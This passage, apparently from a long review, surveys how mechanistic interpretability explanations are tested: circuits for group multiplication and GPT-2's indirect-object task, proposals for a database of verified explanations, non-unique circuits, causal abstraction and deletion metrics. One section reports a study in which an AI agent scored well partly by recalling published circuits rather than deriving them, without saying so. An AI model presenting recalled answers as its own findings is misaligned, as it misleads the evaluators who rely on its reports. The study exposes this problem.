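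Both earlier explanations left out how the units work together. Chughtai and colleagues did not explain how the hidden layer multiplies matrices. Stander and colleagues did not explain why the network chooses particular values when many others would also cancel at the right times, or how the output layer uses the results. The new account also solved the old puzzle of why networks learn one kind of matrix much more often than another of the same size. The smallest set of points has 5 members for the common kind and 10 for the rare kind. A circuit needs a unit for every pair of points, so the common kind takes 25 units and the rare kind 100.

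### Proof as a test

Wu and colleagues tested the explanations by using them to try to guarantee that the network's answers were right. They used an explanation to construct an idealised network and calculated how far its right answer leads the nearest wrong one. They then calculated the most that differences between the real network's outputs and the ideal ones could reduce this lead. If the lead is 5 and the reduction is at most 3, the real network must be right, but if the reduction could be 6, there is no guarantee. The check is only worth doing if it takes less time than running the network on every input, which would give its exact accuracy without any explanation.

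Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on the five-card task. Running every input took 2.20 seconds per network and gave an accuracy of 100%. Using the new explanation took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks, but it guaranteed nothing for about half. In many of the failures, they could see that the network did not fit the explanation, for example because some pairs of points were missing. The coset explanation gave no guarantee above 0% for any network.

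A true explanation can receive a guarantee of 0% if the calculation allows for larger errors than the network makes, and Wu and colleagues admit that this may have happened with the cosets. But when they repeated the earlier causal experiments on a network for which the coset explanation could not hold, the results pointed in the same direction as before. A false explanation can therefore pass a causal test, so a database should record whether anyone has tried the same test on a case where the explanation ought to fail.

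The table shows what a database would have stored as the correct answer after each paper.

| Date | Reference explanation | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | The network multiplies matrices | How the hidden layer does this |
| December 2023 | The network sorts shuffles into families and combines the results | Why it uses these values, and how the output layer uses the results |
| October 2024 | The network uses sets of points that the matrices rearrange | About half of the networks |

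In mid-2023, a method that reported the families of shuffles would have scored badly even though its observation was correct. If the database had then replaced the first answer with the December paper's, a method that reported matrices would have had the same problem in 2024. An accurate entry at that point would have listed both explanations and marked the question as open.

### A proposal for continuous reviewing

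Lan and colleagues use this dispute to argue that peer review is not enough. Both of the first two papers had passed it. They attribute the conflict to inconsistent methods, although Wu and colleagues describe it more as two incomplete accounts of the same networks. Their proposal has three parts:

- A shared platform would collect replications, criticisms, negative results and unfinished experiments, which researchers could add to or revise at any time.
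- Researchers would turn lessons from these results into guidelines. Each guideline would have its own page, where people could argue for or against it with evidence.
- A record of dependencies would link each claim to the experiments and assumptions behind it. If an assumption failed, the system would mark the claims that relied on it as doubtful and alert people who followed them.

Lan and colleagues illustrate the use of guidelines with an invented study of a model that reads patients' symptoms and labels some as urgent. The study uses activation patching to find the components responsible, and measures success by the probability of the word "urgent". An auditor reproduces the results but finds that several of the components have almost no effect on the logit difference between "urgent" and "not urgent". This can happen if patching makes both labels more likely at the expense of other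 words. If it raises the probability of "urgent" from 0.2 to 0.4 and of "not urgent" from 0.1 to 0.2, "urgent" is still twice as likely as "not urgent", so the logit difference doesn't change.

The dependency record would be useful for the GPT-2 circuit because Wang and colleagues identified the S-inhibition heads by their effect on the name movers, then the duplicate token heads by their effect on the S-inhibition heads. If someone showed that a name mover had a different role, the database could flag the claims about the S-inhibition and duplicate token heads for checking. It should not mark those claims as false, since other experiments may support them.

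Nobody has shown that the platform would work. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that it depends on active users they don't yet have, and they hope that public records of reviews and small contributions will attract them. They have built one small tool, which uses a language model to check an explanation against ten guidelines. On a simplified account of the indirect object circuit, the tool marked eight as met and reported no evidence that the result held across different random starting points or ways of breaking ties. The tool checks only the written explanation, which could pass by describing an experiment badly or falsely.

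They also answer the objection that standards would restrict a young field. They want the guidelines to be minimal and open to revision, and they don't want anyone to treat passing them as proof. A harder problem is that discussion alone may not settle a dispute. Wu and colleagues resolved the dispute over group multiplication by finding structure that both earlier teams had missed, rather than by comparing the teams' arguments. A platform might have drawn attention to the conflict sooner, but resolving it would still have required new mathematical work.

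Scores are easier to compare when the answer key is fixed. If one method scores 0.7 and another scores 0.8, but someone revised the key between the two tests, the difference may come from the revision. A database could allow corrections and still keep scores comparable by issuing numbered versions. Testers would report the version they used, and the database would recalculate old scores when an entry changed. This would happen often with entries for ordinary models but rarely with entries for models compiled from a program.

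### A sample entry

An entry for the GPT-2 circuit might look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Model version | GPT-2 small, with a link to the exact weights |
| Input distribution | 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. Averages for removed heads come from the same templates with three unrelated names |
| Claim | 26 attention heads in seven classes find the repeated name and copy the other one. The claim does not cover MLPs |
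| Tests passed | 87% of the logit difference with the circuit alone. Small gaps after removing random sets or whole classes. Every head has an effect of at least 1% |
| Known exceptions | Gaps of up to 3.09 after targeted removals. 23.4% errors when both names are repeated. The model fails without its later MLPs |
| Revision history | November 2022: first version. Later: weaker result from causal scrubbing, not yet confirmed. 2026: accuracy of 79.7% reported, scoring rule to be checked. 2026: some AI models can recite the circuit |

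The model version matters because the head numbers may mean nothing in another model. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, notes that a head's place within its layer is arbitrary, so the same function could end up in a different head even if the same design were trained again. He trained models of four sizes nine times each and looked for heads that attend to the previous token. These heads appeared at about the same stage of training, after roughly 1,000 steps, but their positions varied much more than their timing. He measured only what the heads attended to, so some may not have had the same function. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, a larger version of their model, Wang and colleagues also found that some of the heads that directly affected the answer did not attend to either name.

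A tester could use the entry without treating every part of it as equally certain. A method should lose points for missing head 9.9, because several experiments support that head's role, but not for returning an MLP, because nobody has established which MLPs belong in the circuit. The tester could report such components separately as unresolved. If several methods returned the same one, that would be a reason to investigate it and perhaps revise the entry.

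### Agents that already know the answer

Publishing an entry creates another problem, because language models learn from published papers and may recall an explanation instead of finding it. Haklay and colleagues built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 to explain the components of six published circuits, two of which perform the indirect object task in different models. The agent received the list of components and 20 example prompts, then designed its own experiments. A second language model, GPT-5, matched each description to a role from the original paper. The agent's results looked competitive with the experts' analyses.

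The researchers then asked Claude what it knew about the indirect object circuit. Without running any experiments, it listed the classes of heads and their roles, including the same three name movers and four S-inhibition heads that Wang and colleagues had identified. GPT-5, which served as the judge, also showed signs of remembering the circuit.

The agent's ordinary behaviour had not made this obvious. Claude never said during the analysis that it recognised the task, most of its explanations didn't use the original paper's terms, and it made mistakes. A high score, a natural-sounding explanation or a few errors therefore can't rule out recall.

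An agent can also guess well without remembering a paper. For a task of tracking which object is in which box, Claude did not recognise the published circuit but described a similar procedure from the task alone. The scoring made guessing easier, because the judge had to choose among the published roles. One of the six circuits had only two roles, so a random choice would have been right half the time. A simpler system, which received a fixed set of experimental results and explained them in one attempt, scored about as well as the agent. The agent made an average of 14.2 tool calls per component, but what it learned from them did not count towards its score.

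To find out whether the agent used its evidence at all, Haklay and colleagues mixed the experimental results with a shuffled version of them:

(1 − α) × original + α × shuffled.

Suppose an experiment gives "Mary" a probability of 0.8, and the shuffled version gives it 0.05. At α = 0.5 the agent sees 0.425, and "Mary" may still stand out. At α = 0.9 it sees 0.125, and the pattern has probably disappeared. An agent that relied only on memory would do equally well at any noise level. This agent's accuracy changed little at lower noise levels but fell substantially above α = 0.7, so it did use the evidence. It could still have taken an explanation from memory and kept it because the experiments didn't contradict it.

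The published answers may also be wrong. In one of the circuits, an earlier paper had labelled a head as attending to the previous token. Haklay and colleagues found that on 150 passages of ordinary text, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. The label might still fit the original task better than ordinary text, but the agent's own experiments hadn't consistently supported it either. Because answers were scored against the published label, an agent would have scored higher by reciting the paper than by reporting this correctly.

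### Tuning to a few famous circuits

People can also fit a method to known answers, even without meaning to. Suppose a method has 20 settings, and each has a 50% chance of doing well on any one circuit by luck. If we test the method on three circuits, each setting has a 1/8 chance of doing well on all three. If the settings succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of the 20 does well on all three is 1 − (7/8)²⁰, or about 93%. A researcher who published only the best setting could report three successes for a method that doesn't work.

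Haklay and colleagues warn that the small number of well-studied circuits makes this kind of overfitting more likely, but they did not measure how much it has affected published methods. Results for attribution methods give a better idea of how large the effect could be. On CLEVR-XAI, choosing the baseline that worked best on the benchmark more than doubled Integrated Gradients' score.

One remedy is to keep part of the test private. Lan and colleagues recommend benchmarks such as MIB, which has leaderboards with private test sets, and want researchers to disclose any way test material could have influenced a method. Private inputs make it harder to tune a method to particular sentences, but they do little against recall, because an agent that remembers the name movers can list them whatever the sentences are. Preventing recall would require keeping the circuit itself private.

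But mistakes in a circuit are harder to correct if the circuit is private. Haklay and colleagues could question the label on the previous-token head only because it was public. A database could keep new entries private for a limited period, then publish them for review and replace them with others. This would be a lot of work for ordinary models, since each new entry might take a team of researchers months.

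Another remedy is to use models built from less familiar programs, as Khan and colleagues did, but they acknowledge that the risk remains for circuits in ordinary models. Randomly renumbering the heads within each layer would be an easy partial safeguard. The model adds up the heads' outputs, so their order doesn't affect what it computes. An agent that had memorised "9.9" would then point to the wrong head, although it could still recall that some head in that layer copies names.

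Testers can also measure recall directly by asking an agent to explain the circuit before it runs any experiments, then scoring its answer. If it scores 0.6 from memory and 0.65 after its experiments, the experiments may have contributed very little. This comparison serves the same purpose as the black-box baseline in audits of hidden behaviours.

Haklay and colleagues propose a way to score an agent's grouping of heads with no answer key at all. If two heads have the same role, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output, so the size of the change can serve as a distance between them. They then use a silhouette score, which compares each head's average distance to its own group (a) with its average distance to the nearest other group (b):

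(b − a) / max(a, b).

If a = 0.2 and b = 0.5, the score is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. On the GPT-2 circuit, the experts' groups averaged 0.21, the agent's 0.03 and random groups −0.28. In four of the five circuits tested, groupings with higher scores tended to agree more with the experts' groupings. In the fifth, the indirect object circuit of another model, score and agreement were almost unrelated.

The score doesn't depend on whether the published groups are right, but it tests only how the agent groups the heads, not whether it describes their roles correctly. It also can't detect recall, because an agent that recited the published groups would score 0.21, the same as the experts.

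## Whether a behaviour has only one correct explanation

Anyone who scores methods against an answer key for the GPT-2 circuit assumes that there is one correct circuit. If several different circuits meet the accepted standards equally well, a method could lose points for returning one that the database doesn't list.

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the evidence determines its value. If we know only that two numbers add up to 10, neither is identifiable, because they could be 3 and 7 or 4 and 6. If we also know that the first is larger by 4, they must be 7 and 3. Similarly, an explanation of a network is identifiable if it is the only one that fits the evidence and meets the chosen criteria.

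Outputs alone rarely determine a single correct explanation of a behaviour. For example, XOR is 1 if exactly one of its inputs is 1, and at least two programs compute it. One is (A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B), and another is (A AND NOT B) OR (B AND NOT A).

| A | B | A OR B | A AND B | A AND NOT B | B AND NOT A | Output of both programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
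| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two programs always give the same output, but their intermediate values differ, so an analyst who could look inside a network might find out which program it uses.

Trained networks can also do the same task in different ways. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) describes 30 networks that learned to track whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of 1s. All 30 were 100% accurate. To change the answer as intended more than 90% of the time, an experimenter had to swap at least two hidden units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

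A database could handle this variation by giving each network its own entry. The problem would be harder if several incompatible explanations of a single network with fixed weights could all pass the accepted tests.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) investigated this possibility with networks small enough to search exhaustively. They call two explanations incompatible if both have the same purpose and simplify the network in the same way, but describe different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Their first example was a network with two hidden layers of three units each, which had learned XOR from slightly noisy inputs.

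They tested two strategies. The first locates a circuit and then interprets it. They ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed, and kept those with a circuit error of zero:

circuit error = 1 − (inputs on which the circuit and the network agree ÷ all inputs).

Eighty-five circuits passed. The researchers then looked for ways to read each unit as a logic gate. A reading had to be consistent, meaning that translating a layer's values into 0s and 1s and then applying the gates gave the same result as running the network and then translating.

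A unit can have more than one consistent reading because the analyst chooses the cutoff above which its value counts as 1. Suppose a unit's value is 2 when both inputs are 0, 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 when both are 1. The unit detects "neither" with a cutoff of 1.5 and "not both" with a cutoff of 0.5. XOR is true when "not both" is true and "neither" is false. If a network has two such units, the analyst can read the first as "not both" and the second as "neither", or the other way round. Méloux and colleagues found this ambiguity in one of their trained networks. One circuit had 24 valid interpretations, and the two units swapped roles in half of them.

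The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 altogether.

The second strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for units that hold its intermediate values. It uses interchange interventions, the swaps that Gupta and colleagues used to train the InterpBench models. For example, suppose the main input is (0, 1), but "A AND B" is given the value it has for the input (1, 1). The output of the first XOR program changes from 1 to 0, and the network's output should do the same. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps for which the network and the algorithm agree. Méloux and colleagues tested the two programs in the table and found perfect matches for both in the same network, with 159 different placements in total.

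When the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first strategy. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement of one algorithm, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. The circuit-first figures are underestimates, because the researchers tested only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network.

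The ambiguity is less serious than these counts make it look. Méloux and colleagues listed 56 formulas for XOR for one network, and only four had a valid placement. Two of the four, "at least one and not both" and "not (both or neither)", describe the same procedure, and the other two repeat a step unnecessarily. The tests therefore ruled out most of the algorithms but left it unclear which of two units held the OR. Some of the ambiguity also arises from allowing only two-valued gates. The unit with values 2, 1 and 0 counts the zeros in the input, and an analyst allowed to describe it that way wouldn't have to choose between "neither" and "not both".

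Another objection is that larger networks that do more may have fewer alternative explanations. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, but only up to four gates. They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, searched its last few layers, and found 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain at least one valid circuit, the full network has at least 3,209. This network is still far from a language model, but Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models has to show why.

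### How flexible matching makes the test too easy

The algorithm-first strategy relies on the theory of causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if an analyst can match the algorithm's variables to the network's internal values so that changing a variable has the same effect as changing the matching values.

A variable can be spread across several units. Suppose two units hold p + q and p − q, so that p is half their sum. If p = 3 and q = 1, the units hold 4 and 2. To change p to 5, the analyst converts the two values into p and q, replaces the 3 with 5, and converts back to get 6 and 4. This conversion is called an alignment map. The map in this example is linear, as in most published work, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity.

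Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the test becomes trivial if analysts may use any reversible map. Any algorithm for a task then counts as an abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- No layer loses information, so two different inputs never produce the same activations.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
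- The network's units can be divided up to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the second condition allows a complicated enough map to recover the input from the activations. The map can then compute what the algorithm would output after a swap and, by the third condition, set the activations to produce that output. The analyst therefore credits the network with computation that the map does. Sutter and colleagues compare this to extreme overfitting. The proof shows that such a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples or that it would work on new inputs.

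They therefore also trained maps, in one experiment using the indirect object task and language models with 31 million to 410 million weights. The algorithm had a single variable, which recorded whether the names came in the order ABAB or ABBA. With a complex map, the match was nearly perfect for language models of every size before they were trained, when their weights were random and they couldn't do the task. After training, the match was lower for the two smallest models, which never learned the task. The theorem doesn't cover the results for random models, because it assumes that the network solves the task.

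Linear maps gave more believable results. For the largest model, their accuracy roughly followed the model's own as training progressed, but it was sometimes higher, so even a linear map may learn part of the task. Requiring linear maps also assumes that networks store information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that this isn't always true.

Testing on new inputs is a better safeguard. When Sutter and colleagues tested a complex map on names that weren't in its training data, the map did badly. A database should therefore record what kind of map each entry allows, how well the map does on inputs unlike those used to fit it, and how well the same procedure does on a network with random weights. If the match is 95% for the trained network and 93% for the random one, the 95% is very weak evidence about what training produced. InterpBench mostly avoids the problem because Gupta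 and colleagues chose the component for each variable before training, so nobody has to search for a map.

### Different circuits and shared mechanisms

Nobody can list every explanation of a language model, but researchers can compare the circuits they find under different conditions. In 2026, several teams did this and reached conflicting conclusions about what the differences mean.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested five language models on the same task with different tokens. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, so the correct continuation of "A B C D … A B C" is D. The researchers drew tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common in the training data, and added a mixed control. They ran ACDC three times per condition on each model, which gave 75 circuits.

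The circuits ACDC found for different bands had different connections, and those for rare tokens were larger. Bayat Makou and colleagues call these apparent differences "phantom specialization". They conclude that ACDC returns one of several interchangeable circuits, so the differences do not necessarily mean that the models copy rare and common words by different mechanisms. Connections that appeared only in one band's circuit also helped with the other bands. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most bands shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated runs on the same band gave different circuits that worked equally well.

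The tests could have been too weak to detect real differences, so the researchers also trained small models on a task with two rules. One cue meant that the model should copy a token from the prompt, and another meant that it should use a memorised pairing instead. In six models, ablation confirmed that the two rules relied on different components, and the same tests detected the difference. This makes the main result more convincing, but the tests compared only connections between whole components, so they could have missed differences in how a single component processes rare and common words.

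The study also found that a common way of running a circuit can hide these differences. Suppose a circuit includes the connection from head 1 to head 5 but not the one from head 1 to head 6. Many evaluations keep all of head 1's outgoing connections, so they test a larger circuit than the one the method returned. In the study, this raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Scoring against a database of circuits should therefore include only the connections that the method selected.

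*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), by contrast, varied seven choices in the analysis and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. Both studies may be right. Changing the words in a copying task may not change the mechanism, while changing how an analyst removes components or measures success can change what the circuit has to explain. People building a database therefore can't assume that two circuits are equivalent just because both came from the same model and task. They have to test this by exchanging the circuits' parts or running each circuit on the other's inputs.

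Comparing lists of components is a poor substitute, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) found with six tasks and five models. Li and Subramani found circuits using relevance patching and the averaged-gradient variant of edge attribution patching, and measured overlap by intersection over union.

| Comparison of component circuits | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Same task, different methods | 0.23 |
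| Different tasks, same method (averaged gradients) | 0.56 |

The choice of method thus mattered more than the choice of task, partly because the averaged-gradient circuits consisted largely of the same MLPs for every task. With these circuits, removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. For relevance patching, the difference was 5.4 points.

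Li and Subramani got nearly the opposite result for individual neurons. Circuits made of neurons were specific to their tasks, but they varied greatly from one example to the next. The neurons that appeared in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit, compared with 78% to 89% for whole components. An entry for "the circuit for addition" would therefore be ambiguous unless it also specified the size of the parts and how many examples they had to appear in.

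Even the rule for breaking ties can affect how similar two circuits appear. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained models to choose the next step of simple logical proofs and compared the circuits of an ordinary model with those of one in which 75% of the weights were zero. The groups of connections overlapped little. The ten top-ranked attention heads overlapped much more, but this overlap fell sharply when the researchers broke ties at random.

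Suppose four heads in each model have useful scores and all the others tie at zero. If the software fills the remaining six places in each ten-head circuit with the lowest-numbered heads, two circuits can share those six heads even though none of their useful heads match. The numbering alone then produces an overlap of 6/14 = 0.43.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same behaviour, because different sets of components can have nearly the same total effect. Suppose six components add 4, 3, 5, 2, −4 and −3 to the right answer's lead over its nearest rival, giving the full model a lead of 7. The first two components alone also give 7, and so do the third and fourth, which are an entirely separate pair. Six components have only 64 subsets, but 40 have more than a trillion, so near-matches become hard to avoid. A near-match is enough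 because a small change in the lead doesn't change the answer. The theorem concerns which circuits exist, so it doesn't establish how often a particular method would return the wrong one.

The ambiguity may also depend on the input. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of small groups of neurons in language models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. This may be because a small intervention is enough to change a low-confidence answer. If so, a database would get clearer reference circuits from high-confidence cases.

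### A formal guarantee for replacement networks

Many explanations of language models describe a stand-in, such as a sparse autoencoder, instead of the model itself. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out how to prove a limit on the difference between the two. They take a sentence, define a region of activations that covers rewordings of it, and use software to calculate a number δ such that

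|layer's value − stand-in's value| ≤ δ

for every activation in the region and every number in the layer. If δ is 0.1 and the layer holds 2.0 somewhere, the stand-in must hold between 1.9 and 2.1. Testing thousands of sentences couldn't give this guarantee, because the worst case might be one that nobody tried.

For GPT-2, the proven limit was below 1 in an early layer but much larger in later ones. Deliberate attacks also found larger differences in later layers, so cautious calculations alone didn't cause the increase. Training the stand-in with the proof in mind reduced the limit by about 90% in one layer.

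The proof doesn't show that a behaviour has several correct explanations, or that the labels on the stand-in's features are right. It also covers only one layer at a time. Ladner and Althoff built the regions for each layer separately because the software couldn't yet follow the changes through the whole model.

They also found by experiment that replacing one word with a synonym changed many of the 20 most active features. In the worst layer of GPT-2, the overlap between the old and new sets was only 0.27. Even after the improved training, they could guarantee only that two or three of the 20 would remain after a rewording. The stand-in may not be the cause, since GPT-2 itself changed its predicted next word for 21% of the single-synonym edits. A database that uses a list of active features as the reference explanation should therefore store rewordings of each input and record whether the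 model's own behaviour changed.

### Accepting a set of answers

One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique to be useful. Physicists can describe the same motion with either Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which make identical predictions from different basic quantities. Méloux and colleagues mention this example and suggest that several explanations may be acceptable if each lets people predict or control the model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, also by Méloux and colleagues, adds that a method that can't distinguish between several explanations should report all of them, not an arbitrary one.

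A database entry could list several accepted circuits for one behaviour. Suppose they are {1, 2, 3} and {1, 4, 5}, and a method returns {1, 4, 5}. This circuit shares only one of five distinct components with the first accepted circuit, an overlap of 0.2, but it matches the second exactly and should get full marks. The circuit {1, 2, 5} would have an overlap of 0.5 with each, but it may not work if components 2 and 3 are useful only as a pair. The tester should therefore run the returned circuit as well as compare it with the list.

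The entry could also distinguish required from optional parts. Component 1 is in both accepted circuits, so a method should lose points for missing it. The other components are needed only in certain combinations. Bayat Makou and colleagues similarly recommend repeating the extraction and keeping the connections that appear in most runs.

Somebody still has to decide which explanations are equivalent. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. To test this without having to state the interpretations, they make altered versions of each model by changing parts that don't matter for the task, then check whether an altered version resembles its own original more than it resembles the other model. If the two models work in the same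 way, the altered version should be closer to its original only about half the time.

Sun and Toneva tried this test on six hand-written programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the programs sort the list and two count its members. They trained 100 networks to follow each program and compared the networks on a scale where 1 means indistinguishable. Networks that followed the same program scored high. Those that followed different sorting programs averaged 0.43 with one another and 0.01 with those that followed counting programs. The test can therefore detect partial similarity as well as full equivalence. But for ordinary models, it relies on an existing circuit to identify which parts don't matter. If that circuit is incomplete, the altered versions may no longer work in the same way as the original.

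A long list of accepted answers also makes an entry easier to pass. The database should include the rate at which random answers would be accepted, since a perfect score is weak evidence that a method works if a third of all circuits qualify.

### Adding criteria

Another reply is to keep a single reference explanation and choose it by a stricter rule, such as simplicity. That rule would have favoured the 13-head version of the indirect object circuit, although it is less complete than the 26-head version. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that one extra unit justifies dismissing a completely different explanation.

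Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help when two are equally simple. Suppose components A and B both copy the input X, and the output is A OR B. A circuit containing only A reproduces every output, as does an equally simple one containing only B. Méloux and colleagues use this kind of symmetry in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* to argue that no even-handed preference would favour one circuit over the other.

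A rule requiring completeness would settle this case by accepting only the circuit with both A and B. In a large model, though, a complete explanation might be too long for anyone to understand. A database that used criteria like these would have to state them in each entry, and a method designed for a different criterion might need a separate score.

### Scoring predictions about new interventions

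A third option is to score what an explanation predicts. Méloux and colleagues' framework in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes this precise. Researchers specify a collection of questions about the network, the explanations they will consider, and a measure of error D. The score of an explanation e is

L(e) = the average of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q) over the questions q.

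The explanation is identifiable if exactly one candidate has the lowest L. In the example with A and B, suppose the only questions are what the network outputs when X is 0 and when X is 1. "A alone", "B alone" and "A OR B" all have an error of 0. Suppose we then add two questions about the output when X is 0, one where an experimenter sets A to 1 and one where the experimenter sets B to 1. The network outputs 1 both times. "A alone" gets the question about B wrong and "B alone" gets the question about A wrong, so each has an error of 1/4, while "A OR B" still has an error of 0. If researchers had agreed to consider only single-component explanations, "A alone" and "B alone" would still be tied.

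New interventions can also show which of the two XOR units detects "neither". For the input (0, 1), both units hold 1 and the output is 1. An experimenter then sets the first unit to 2, its value for the input (0, 0). If that unit detects "not both", the output should stay at 1. If it detects "neither", the output should fall to 0. At most one of these readings can pass this test, although both passed the consistency test.

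A database built on this idea would store interventions and their measured results, and would not need a reference explanation. This would be especially useful for ordinary models, because testers can measure an intervention's effect without knowing the mechanism. They could also generate new interventions for every test, which would make it harder for an agent to succeed by recalling a published circuit.

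The score would need some limit on the size of an explanation, because a complete copy of the network would predict everything without explaining anything. A method that returns only a list of components would also need a rule for turning the list into predictions. Two explanations may disagree so rarely that telling them apart takes a great many experiments. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, the number of swaps needed to check a claim rose roughly with the inverse square of the difference to be detected. If 100 swaps are enough to detect a difference of 0.1 in success rates, a difference of 0.01 takes about 10,000. Testers can reduce the number of swaps needed by choosing the interventions on which the competing explanations disagree most.

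## Whether success on known cases carries over to ordinary models

Researchers would use a database of verified explanations to choose methods for models that aren't in it. This assumes that a method that finds the right explanation when researchers already know it will probably also find it when they don't. That assumption could be wrong even if every entry in the database were correct. For instance, a method that does well on small networks that keep each step in one place might do badly on a large network that spreads each step over hundreds of components.

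Success on known cases would be more convincing evidence about ordinary models if methods ranked in roughly the same order on both, and if their scores held steady as the known cases became larger and more realistic. If a method's accuracy fell from 90% to 60% when the networks became ten times larger, nobody should expect it to work on even larger ones. Khan and colleagues' results are a small reason for caution, because Gemini described the components of known circuits best but got only one of ten right in Llama-3-8B.

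To compare rankings of methods on known cases and on ordinary models, researchers need a way to score methods on ordinary models, which lack reference explanations. If the rankings disagree, the problem may be with the known cases or with these substitute scores.

### Deletion tests

For attribution methods, the usual substitute is a deletion test, like the one DeYoung and colleagues ran on ERASER's datasets. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, examine two widely used versions. Comprehensiveness removes the words of a text one at a time, starting with the most important, and averages the fall in the output. Sufficiency starts with no words, adds them in the same order, and averages the gap that remains. For a text x with L words and a model output f,

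comprehensiveness = 1/(L + 1) × Σ [f(x) − f(x without its top l words)]

sufficiency = 1/(L + 1) × Σ [f(x) − f(only the top l words of x)],

where l runs from 0 to L. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency, so Zhou and Shah subtract the second from the first.

Suppose a model gives a three-word review a 0.9 probability of being positive. Removing the words one at a time lowers the probability to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4, so comprehensiveness is (0 + 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.5)/4 = 0.35. Adding them back one at a time raises it from 0.4 to 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, so sufficiency is (0.5 + 0.1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.15. The combined score is 0.35 − 0.15 = 0.20.

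This calculation needs only the model, the text and a ranking, so a method can search for the ranking with the highest score without any theory of what makes a word important. Zhou and Shah call such scores "solvable". Their search tries each word in first place, keeps the 100 best partial rankings, adds a word to each, and repeats until every word is ranked. On a classifier of film reviews, it scored 0.720, against 0.649 for LIME and 0.218 for the plain gradient. It was also slightly faster than LIME.

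Some tests can be solved without a search. One checks whether removing the top-ranked word changes the model's decision. No method can beat removing each word in turn and ranking the words by the effect, because that is the same calculation as the test. Both the test and this method also miss features that are each enough for the decision on their own, like the missed payment and the bankruptcy.

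A method that maximises a score may not describe the model any better. Zhou and Shah looked for signs of this and found few. Their method had to remove 25.2% of the words to change a decision, compared with 28.1% for LIME. When they added noise to the rankings, its scores fell only slightly faster than those of other methods. They recommend the method and don't reject the deletion scores. But these checks also remove words, so they are closely related to the score the method was built to maximise.

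They also ran a test with known answers by giving the reviews random labels, planting text that revealed the labels, and retraining the model. The table compares the methods' deletion scores on the original model with the precision of their top-ranked words on the planted text. Reviews of both classes contained revealing words in the first and last planted tests, but only one class did in the middle one.

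| Method | Deletion score | Added sentence, both classes | Added sentence, one class | Replaced words, both classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 0.720 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| LIME | 0.649 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| SHAP | 0.578 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.481 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Removing one word | 0.469 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.40 |
| Gradient | 0.218 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.50 |

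The gradient had by far the worst deletion score but found added sentences nearly as well as LIME. The search was best only when just one class had an added sentence. Zhou and Shah explain that deleting the sentence then produces a text like those in the other class, as a deletion test requires. When both classes have a revealing sentence, deleting it from a text doesn't make the text resemble the other class. A deletion score on an ordinary model therefore only loosely indicates how well a method finds planted text, and success at finding planted text probably doesn't predict the deletion score well either.

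Zhou and Shah point out that a test with known answers isn't solvable, meaning that a method can't directly optimize its score, because the tester uses information that the method doesn't have. This is a strong argument for a database, even though deletion tests take much less work, but it holds only while the answers stay hidden. Zhou and Shah also accept that such tests cover only the kinds of truth that somebody can plant.

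### Evaluation without a ground truth

In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) propose scoring explanations without reference explanations. They argue that a score should be able to change when the input or the model changes, but shouldn't depend on how the model treats artificial inputs unlike the real data.

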